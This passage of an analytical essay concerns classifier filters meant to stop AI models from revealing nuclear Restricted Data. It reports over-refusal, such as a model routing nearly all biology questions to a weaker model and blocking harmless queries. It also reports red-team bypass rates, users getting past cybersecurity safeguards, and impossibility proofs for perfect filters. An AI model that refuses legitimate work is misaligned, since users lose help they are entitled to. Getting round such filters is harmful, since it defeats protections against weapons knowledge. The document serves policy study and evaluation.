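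These testers often had more help than an ordinary attacker would. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the British institute and its American counterpart detailed content policies, direct access to the classifiers' scores and models with no safeguards. The testers found several weaknesses, which Anthropic patched or used to improve its safeguards, and one led it to redesign part of the system. A filter that survives this kind of testing has passed a harder test than one that only outsiders have attacked. Because the testers had this access, the seven hours don't show how long a stranger would need, and the institute expected a novice to take far longer.

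Evaluators with access can also tell which safeguard is stopping hazardous requests. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of hazardous requests that the model always refused with all its safeguards on. When OpenAI switched off the biology classifiers, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the same requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them even without the classifiers. Someone who tested the model only with all its safeguards on would have recorded 100 percent refusal both before and after the update.

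Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares companies' models by the chance that a single attempt gets past their safeguards. Its test items are private so that developers can't train on them. For chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Neon's figure for biological weapons was 6.2 percent. Even at 1.4 percent, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Cunningham and colleagues counted only methods that worked on most of their questions.

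### The cost to ordinary users

A filter that refuses everything would pass all these tests, so a filter's results mean little without the number of harmless questions it refuses. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on a month of real traffic and found that it would refuse 0.05 percent of queries, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier published system.

A filter's average refusal rate over all traffic can be low even if it refuses much of what a small group of users asks. Suppose one query in a thousand is about a nuclear subject, and the filter refuses only queries of that kind. If it refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, it refuses half of the nuclear queries.

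Biologists have had roughly this experience. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the model's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model so that it could release Fable for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier. The August update reduced these diversions by about 85 percent, mostly by allowing everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Professional questions in virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

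The August update kept what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a range of questions that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. A wide margin is a sensible way to reduce misses when a developer can't locate the boundary precisely. An uncleared developer knows the boundary of Restricted Data even less well, so it would need a wider margin.

How often a model refuses harmless questions can change quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tests models on 542 expert-written prompts, some hazardous and some harmless or borderline. On October 29, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the prompts that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. A week later it answered 56.7 percent, while still refusing about 99 percent of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7 became less strict over the autumn, and its refusals of hazardous prompts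 fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent.

Opus 5.5's improvement is encouraging because it shows that a developer can sometimes reduce false positives without an obvious rise in misses. But SecureBio asked these questions directly, so the 99 percent figure is little evidence of what would happen with persistent attackers. Because of the changes, a certificate issued in October might also describe a filter that no longer existed in November.

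### Why proof is out of reach

No number of failed attacks rules out a successful one tomorrow. A proof would, and computer scientists have asked whether one is possible.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues started from a classic result in computer science, that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. For example, a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever print the word "peanut". If we took a program that prints nothing and added a final instruction to print "peanut", the new program would print the word if and only if the original one stops. The checker would then reveal whether the original program stops, which no program can do in every case, so a perfect checker can't exist.

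A language model can write programs, and no filter can correctly judge every possible program by what it would do when run. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that this limit doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and answers have limited length.

They offered a second argument for answers of limited length. They assumed that the model can follow any instruction for transforming a text, and that a filter must forbid whatever a reader could interpret as forbidden, even through a private convention unavailable to the filter. Since any text could stand for any other under some convention, the filter must forbid everything or nothing. The requirement to account for private conventions is extremely strict, and a convention elaborate enough to turn a weather report into a secret might have to contain the secret already.

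*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some procedure can always decide whether a text is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, because a program can search for them. But no procedure can always decide whether a program would ever take a harmful action, so any filter meant to block such programs makes infinitely many mistakes.

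If answers have a maximum length, however, there are only finitely many possible answers, so a complete list of correct decisions exists in principle, although there is no general method for producing it. For Restricted Data, officials would have to label every answer and share the list with the developer. Computability is a much smaller obstacle to a perfect nuclear filter than access to officials' decisions, since most answers about reactors are ordinary sentences and the difficulty is knowing how officials have labeled them.

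A filter can also make infinitely many mistakes and still be accurate in use, because most of the texts it gets wrong may never appear. Amer and colleagues give a simple argument for this. However many answers a model could write, some finite collection accounts for, say, 99.9 percent of those it gives. A filter with correct labels for that collection could pass the permitted answers in it and block everything else. It would release nothing forbidden and wrongly block fewer than one answer in a thousand. Nobody would build such a filter, but the example shows that the theorem sets no minimum average error rate.

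A filter's average accuracy matters less when someone is looking for its mistakes. Suppose a fraction *α* of all uses comes from attackers, each attempt succeeds with probability *σ*, and each success does at least *λ* of harm. The expected harm per use is then at least *ασλ*, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. If 10 uses in a million come from attackers and 5 percent of those succeed, there is one leak in every two million uses, or about 500 a year for a service with a billion annual uses.

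Even if a filter can make correct decisions in principle, it may not be able to make them in a reasonable time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no filter much faster than the model can distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a long computation to open.

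They also proved that for any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They concluded that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety.

Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof behave in contrived ways, but say cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses become real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the result seriously. But the proof establishes only that some models defeat outside filters, and gives no estimate of how often an ordinary commercial model would. It also doesn't cover every design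 in use. The newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested reads the model's internal activity, which an outside filter can't see.

In Ball and colleagues' result about answers, neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm. An uncleared developer is in a similar position with DOE's classification guides, but officials write those guides for people to apply, whereas the proof uses a standard chosen to be hard to recognize.

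These theorems all rule out a guarantee in the worst case. Antivirus programs face the same limits and are still worth running. Amer and colleagues recommend that people who write rules for AI outputs state what error rate they will tolerate, under what pattern of use and against what kind of attacker. A developer could test a filter against a rule like that. The definition of Restricted Data sets no tolerated error rate, so it gives developers no equivalent standard to test against.

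### How well people do

A filter might fairly be judged against the people who now do the job. The Department of Energy's checks of historical records opened by other agencies provide some evidence of how well they do it. In February 2000, the department told Congress about an audit of approximately 52 million publicly available pages (Department of Energy, 2000). Its later reports gave the number of additional pages examined and the number found to contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that is still classified despite its name.

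| Report to Congress | Pages examined | Pages with classified nuclear information | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, seventh report | About 2 million | 94 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Department of Energy, twelfth report | About 1.28 million | 574 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Department of Energy, nineteenth report | 150,960 | 115 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Department of Energy, twenty-first report | 2,591,400, on microfilm | 9 | 1 in 288,000 |

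The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. The gap more likely reflects how the collections differed than how well the reviewers worked. Some collections may have contained far more nuclear information to begin with, or DOE may have chosen some because it expected to find mistakes in them.

For the same reason, these figures are not miss rates. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many classified pages the original reviewers saw, including those they correctly withheld. Across the four batches, about one released page in 7,600 contained classified nuclear information. If one page in 1,000 contained it before review, the reviewers caught about 87 percent of those pages; if one in 100 did, they caught nearly 99 percent. The reports don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and DOE's second check may have missed some pages too.

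A filter's results are just as easy to misread. If 10 conversations in a million are concerning and the filter detects 94.8 percent of them, about one conversation in two million will be concerning and unflagged. This looks better than any of DOE's batches, but only because almost nobody is asking about weapons. A filter that caught nothing would leave one in 100,000, which is still better than three of the four batches.

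Aftergood (2006) reported that 16 of the 115 pages in the nineteenth report contained Restricted Data and 99 contained Formerly Restricted Data. The most common mistake was releasing the locations of old nuclear weapons depots, although some pages contained information related to weapon design. A place name in a military memo doesn't look like a nuclear secret, so a filter trained to recognize weapons development could easily miss it too.

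People had one advantage over a chatbot, which is that DOE could withdraw the pages from public access, and many of those pages may have had few readers before it did.

### Testing against secret labels

Testing a filter requires correctly labeled examples. Biology already has a mild version of this difficulty, because researchers leave the most dangerous questions out of public test sets. Anthropic reported that its biology classifiers blocked 64.6 percent of one public set, 72.3 percent of another and all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. It had not expected to block everything in the public sets, since they omit the questions that worried it most. A reader who saw only the public results might conclude that the filter was poor, even though it was meant to block other material.

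But Anthropic's own staff could read the internal questions. For Restricted Data, a developer without clearances may not see the hardest test items or the correct labels, so cleared people would have to run the test.

Evaluators would first have to choose the text to test the filter on. Paragraphs from classified documents are readily available, but a chatbot's explanations read differently, and a filter might work well on the documents and badly on the explanations. The model's own answers would be more realistic, but a derivative classifier would have to label each one, and publishing how many contained secrets would tell people whether the model was worth asking for them. The evaluators could avoid that disclosure by writing the test answers themselves in a chatbot's style. The score would then measure the filter without revealing what secrets the model can produce.

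If a filter catches all 300 classified answers in a test, evaluators can be about 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 99 percent of similar ones. To support a rate of 99.9 percent with the same confidence, it would have to catch all of about 3,000. Labeling each answer takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree about borderline cases. Two reviewers could label every answer independently and publish how often they agreed, because evaluators can't reliably measure filter errors that are rarer than the mistakes in the labels.

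The Department of Energy (DOE) has published error figures about secret material before. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Energy to report inadvertent releases of Restricted Data to the armed services committees. DOE published the nineteenth of these reports with deletions, but left in the numbers of pages, documents and mistakes. Evaluators of a filter could likewise publish how many answers they tested, how many classified ones the filter missed and how many unclassified ones it blocked. They could also give the date, the filter's version and the hours attackers had spent on it. SecureBio already publishes much of this for biology, including which safeguards were on during each test.

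The evaluators would have to withhold examples, and probably any breakdown by topic. If a table showed that the filter missed 40 percent of secrets about one component, readers would know which topic to probe.

Even an overall score can leak information if the developer can get it repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits two versions of a filter that differ only in whether they block one phrase. If the version that blocks the phrase detects more secrets, the phrase appears in at least one classified item. The evaluators could limit this by rounding the scores, restricting the number of submissions and regularly replacing the test items. Those precautions would also keep the developer from tuning the filter to one test, but they would make it harder to see whether a small change had helped.

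Someone would also have to choose an evaluator. NNSA has the experts, but it helped create the nuclear classifier and would be evaluating its own work. Congress's auditor, which investigated DOE's declassification errors in 1979, could do the evaluation instead if it borrowed enough people who understand the classification guides. Either way, the public would have to trust labels it isn't allowed to see.

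## Who is responsible under the law, and what a filter cannot reach

If a filter misses an answer and a chatbot gives Restricted Data to a stranger, the government could prosecute whoever was responsible or ask a court to stop the service from doing it again. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act for people who disclose things they have or know, so it is hard to say how the Act applies to a program's answer.

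### Who communicated the secret

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers anyone who "lawfully or unlawfully" possesses, has access to or controls information involving Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it. The person must also have intended, or had reason to expect, a certain kind of harm.

A prosecutor would first have to show that the answer contained Restricted Data. If the model had derived a fact from public sources, the developer could invoke the special conditions for private information, though these may not help if DOE had already classified that fact.

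The developer might also deny ever having the information, since nobody there knew the fact before the model produced it. But "control over" is a broad phrase, and the answer was on the developer's servers before the user saw it. An output filter makes the denial harder, because the developer clearly controls an answer that it holds back while a program checks it.

A person must then have communicated the information. The model is unlikely to count as one, since the Code of Federal Regulations defines a person as an individual, a company, a government or a similar entity. The obvious candidate is the company that runs the service. Its model composes the answers, which weakens any comparison to a telephone company that carries calls without knowing what the callers say. If a second company has built its own product on the model, a prosecutor would have to decide which company disclosed the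 answer, or whether both did.

The user faces less legal risk. Under the next section of the U.S. Code, acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A student who receives a classified detail in a physics lesson has no such intent. But if the student posts the answer online, that is disclosure, and the looser "reason to believe" standard applies.

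### What the developer had reason to believe

Someone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who discloses it with only "reason to believe" that it will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, but its executives would care about the prison term. Few developers would intend either result, so a case against one would probably depend on what it had reason to believe.

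Zhang and Henderson, a graduate student and a professor at Princeton, think this would be easier to prove than it sounds. They point out that Judge Warren did not closely examine what the editors of *The Progressive* believed beforehand. Once the government had shown that the article could do harm, he more or less assumed their "reason to believe." By analogy, if a model combined sensitive nuclear concepts that nobody had disclosed together, a court could infer that its developer had reason to expect harm.

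They add that developers have made statements that a prosecutor could read to a jury as evidence against them. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed the world was "substantially closer" to real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI than it had been a year earlier.

The analogy has several weaknesses. DOE had told the magazine that a significant portion of the article was secret, and the editors decided to publish it anyway. A developer normally gets no such notice about a particular answer. Its public warning shows that it expected models in general to become dangerous, but that doesn't mean it had reason to believe a particular reply would help a foreign government. A developer with a billion users may be almost certain that some answer will eventually do harm without having any reason to suspect the one in question.

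Warren also loosened the statute's wording. The statute requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause injury or secure an advantage. Warren found that the editors had reason to believe publishing the data "would injure" the country or give a foreign nation an advantage, which doesn't require anyone in particular to use it. He was ruling only on a preliminary injunction; in a criminal trial, the government would have to prove the same point beyond a reasonable doubt.

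If NNSA told a developer that its model had given a specific classified answer, and the developer left the model running unchanged, the situation would look much more like the 1979 case. NNSA gives Anthropic only general results, which protects secrets but also limits what the company can have reason to believe.

### How likely a case is

Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability even when a model has only synthesized public sources. This conclusion seems too confident because it relies on Warren's unreviewed ruling and gives little weight to the special rule for private information. Their argument is more convincing as a warning that developers can't safely assume that using public sources protects them from liability.

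The government also has reasons not to bring such a case. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that prosecuting someone for disclosing Restricted Data may require declassifying some of it as evidence, so officials tend to deal with leaks administratively. When they prosecute, they often use the Espionage Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, had shared Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead.

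Under the U.S. Code, only the Attorney General may bring an action for a violation of the Atomic Energy Act. So a competitor or an advocacy group that found a secret in a chatbot's answer could report it but couldn't sue under the Act.

A developer is more likely to receive a subpoena than an indictment. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a company for what they need to evaluate its model's outputs. That would be disruptive even if no charges followed.

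The government could also seek an injunction. The U.S. Code allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop anyone who has violated the Act or is about to, or to order them to comply with it. In the magazine case, the judge could read the article before forbidding its publication, but a court can't read answers a model hasn't produced yet. An order not to disclose any Restricted Data would give the developer no more information than the statute does, while an order listing the forbidden facts would itself be secret. A court might instead order the developer to install a filter, but it would then have to decide how many misses to allow.

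### Would a filter help the developer in court?

A filter that blocks answers is good evidence against intent, since a company that wanted to help a foreign weapons program would be unlikely to pay for one. A developer that has tested its filter carefully can also dispute "reason to believe" by saying that it expected the filter to stop dangerous answers.

A prosecutor could use the same filter to show that the developer knew its model might reveal secrets. The filter's logs could be more damaging than the filter itself. If a classifier gave a conversation a very high score and the company delivered the answer anyway, the log shows that the company had a warning about that exchange. A filter that only flags conversations produces many such warnings without stopping the disclosures. If a reviewer has identified a user as dangerous and the service keeps answering them, the developer will struggle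 to claim it had no reason to expect harm.

A company that never looks at its conversations and publishes no risk reports leaves less evidence of what it knew, which creates a bad incentive. But ignorance is not a safe defense, because "reason to believe" could cover a developer that had plenty of information and chose not to look at it. A filter that blocks answers would probably help a careful developer's legal position more than it hurt, while one that only monitors them could help or hurt. No court has decided the question.

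### Whether the First Amendment protects the answers

Restricting a model's answers may also violate the First Amendment, but the courts have so far avoided deciding whether those answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge considered the question in a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged a teenager to kill himself. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, and the parties settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* found in 2026 that there was still no definitive guidance.

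The judge did make one ruling that could help developers. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. This avoids the question of whether a program can be a speaker. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that courts have focused too much on that question, since the First Amendment has protected listeners separately from speakers for half a century.

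Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think a model has no speech rights of its own, but its output is probably protected when a person uses it to express something, much as a corporation's spending on political speech is. Their theory fits a user who asks for help with an essay better than one who asks how a weapon works, because the second user isn't trying to express anything. The right to receive information is the better argument for the second user.

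Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the practical argument that without speech protection, the government could dictate what chatbots output on political subjects such as gender. Lyons also thinks many outputs are protected. Neither argument would stop the government from restricting nuclear secrets, because it can restrict even protected speech if its reasons are strong enough.

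How strong the government's reasons must be depends on how it restricts speech. To stop an answer in advance, which is a prior restraint, it would have to meet the demanding standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, however severe. A law that restricts a category of speech because of its content faces a somewhat easier test, in which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to designated terrorist groups, and didn't require proof that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack. Keeping weapon designs from hostile governments is at least as compelling an interest. But the definition of Restricted Data also covers a great deal of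 harmless information about reactors, so a court might find that a law based on it restricts too much speech.

A company can filter its own product without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government, but a law requiring the filter would raise one. Mark and Scher explain that when officials must approve speech in advance, courts expect clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and a government justification for each refusal. A mandatory nuclear filter based on secret guides would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards, since the developer couldn't read them.

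Developers also face ordinary lawsuits over what their models tell people. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* mentions a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against them. It also discusses *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which an appeals court worried that holding authors liable for physical injuries would make them stop writing about anything that could lead to one. Developers could likewise block all of nuclear physics to avoid one prosecution.

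### When the model itself might be secret

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer runs a closed model on its own servers and can stop it from communicating secrets, only the outputs may be born classified. If the developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, or weights, and run it without a filter. If users can retrieve nuclear information from those weights, Zhang and Henderson suggest that the whole model might be Restricted Data, or only the weights responsible for that information.

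The regulations support part of this. They define classified matter as "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information", which could easily include a file of weights. But that definition doesn't depend on who can open the file. A secret report locked in a safe is still secret, and by the same reasoning a closed model that contained a secret would be classified matter even with a perfect filter. The developer's uncleared engineers would then have no right to possess the model.

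The better objection is that a model may produce a fact without containing it. A calculator can give the product of any two eight-digit numbers, but nobody would say it contains all those products. If a model has memorized a passage from a leaked document, the weights contain the passage in a fairly ordinary sense. If it works out an answer only when somebody asks the right question, it is more like the calculator. Most models probably do some of both, and nobody can reliably tell which weights are responsible for a particular fact, so classifying only those weights would be very hard.

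Publishing weights could also change who communicates the secret. When someone runs a downloaded model, their own computer generates the answer and no company sends it to them. A prosecutor would have to argue that the developer disclosed the information when it released the weights, perhaps months before anyone asked the question.

The government might have a stronger constitutional case for restricting a model's weights than for restricting its answers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. As they read it, an appeals court declined to protect object code in a case about encryption software. They also cite a 2008 case in which a court upheld charges against an engineer for illegally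 exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

But a legal victory after the release would achieve little. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign persons, reportedly because users had found ways past their cybersecurity safeguards. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* reports that Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. It could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that such measures won't always work after a release, particularly for open-source models. People who have already downloaded the weights can keep and copy them.

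### State laws and federal guidance

States have tried to regulate some of the same risks. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB-1047, which would have made developers liable in some circumstances for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons, but the bill never became law. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may preempt, or override, the nuclear parts of such laws. They reason that the Act covers nuclear information so thoroughly that Congress may have left no room for states to regulate it. They also point out that the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws.

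The second point isn't quite right. Under the U.S. Code, the Act's criminal sections on Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". A court could read "other laws" to include state laws or only federal ones. California could also argue that its bill regulated deaths and not information. If Zhang and Henderson are right, though, the Attorney General's control over enforcement matters more, because a state couldn't use its own law when the federal government decided not to act.

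They want the federal government to set thresholds for when a model raises concerns about nuclear secrets, and to explain how developers should test for them. Large companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller ones need a process that anyone can use. The existing process is rudimentary. Anyone may write to the Director of DOE's Office of Classification with questions about its policies, and the Director tries to reply within 60 days. A developer might hesitate to ask about a particular answer from its model, since the government sued *The Progressive* after the magazine asked DOE to check an article.

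Some of the technical work began under President Biden, whose *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed DOE to develop rapid tests of models' nuclear and radiological risks, including tests that use Restricted Data. It is unclear whether any federal AI proposal or guidance from 2026 addresses how the born-classified rule applies to models. DOE's proposal that year to set an expiry date for the Restricted Data regulations was about reviewing old rules, not AI. Secret guidance would be of limited use to small developers. Semafor reported that the White House didn't plan to publish details of its framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and a nuclear equivalent would presumably be even more secret.

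### Where a filter has no effect

A filter works only where somebody chooses to run it. A person with a downloaded model can leave it out, and a foreign developer may have no reason to include it. Some foreign developers are willing to filter. Mark and Scher point out, for example, that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But DeepSeek follows the Chinese government's rules about what to suppress, and those don't include American classification guides.

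American law has limited power over a foreign developer. The criminal section begins with "whoever" and states no geographic limit, but American courts usually presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. DOE's procedure for classifying private information refers to "persons in the United States". Even if a prosecutor convinced a court that the statute applies abroad, the developer's staff and servers could be out of reach.

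Foreign users of American models pose the reverse problem. According to an analysis in Just Security, a foreign adversary doesn't need a model's weights if it can get controlled technical information by asking a public chatbot. An output filter helps prevent this, so even a developer that guards its weights perfectly has a reason to use one.

A filter also cannot restrict access to the books and reports that a model learned from. Someone who gets a refusal can still look for the facts in a library, where they may be scattered but nobody checks what a reader concludes from them. The filter withholds only the model's help in finding and combining those facts.

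### Removing the documents a model learns from

A developer can also remove sensitive documents before training. The main advantage over an output filter is that the removal still has some effect after somebody downloads the model, because a user can't switch it off. Removing the documents could also strengthen the argument that the weights contain no secrets.

The developer still has to recognize which documents to remove, and without the classification guides it has the same labeling problem as before. Removing too little leaves secrets in, while removing everything on nuclear physics would produce a model that couldn't help a reactor operator or a medical physicist. The developer would also have to protect any record of what it removed, because the record would show anyone looking for secrets which documents to read.

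Removing documents from the training data also doesn't reliably prevent inference, because a model can sometimes work out a fact that its training documents never state, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities. A model with a search tool can find the missing documents on the web, and a user can paste them into a conversation or train a downloaded model on them.

Removing documents is therefore most useful for a leaked report or a rare technical detail that nothing else in the library would reveal.

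### Controlling the material instead

Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if an ordinary person with an AI model can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps toward a weapon. John Aristotle Phillips drew the same conclusion in 1976, when he used his student paper to argue for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

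Guards, inventories and inspections of nuclear material don't depend on keeping anyone ignorant. A person who has read every secret document still can't make a nuclear weapon without the material. These controls apply whether the person used an American chatbot, a foreign one or a library.

They are weaker against governments. A country that already has reactors or enrichment plants may be able to make its own material, and a good explanation could save it time, which was Warren's main concern. Inspectors can detect some diversions, but only where a government lets them in.

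Material controls also don't protect secrets that are dangerous for other reasons. An adversary that learns how to defeat an American warhead, or what distinguishes a submarine's reactor, can use the information without acquiring any plutonium. The government still has to rely on secrecy to protect those facts.
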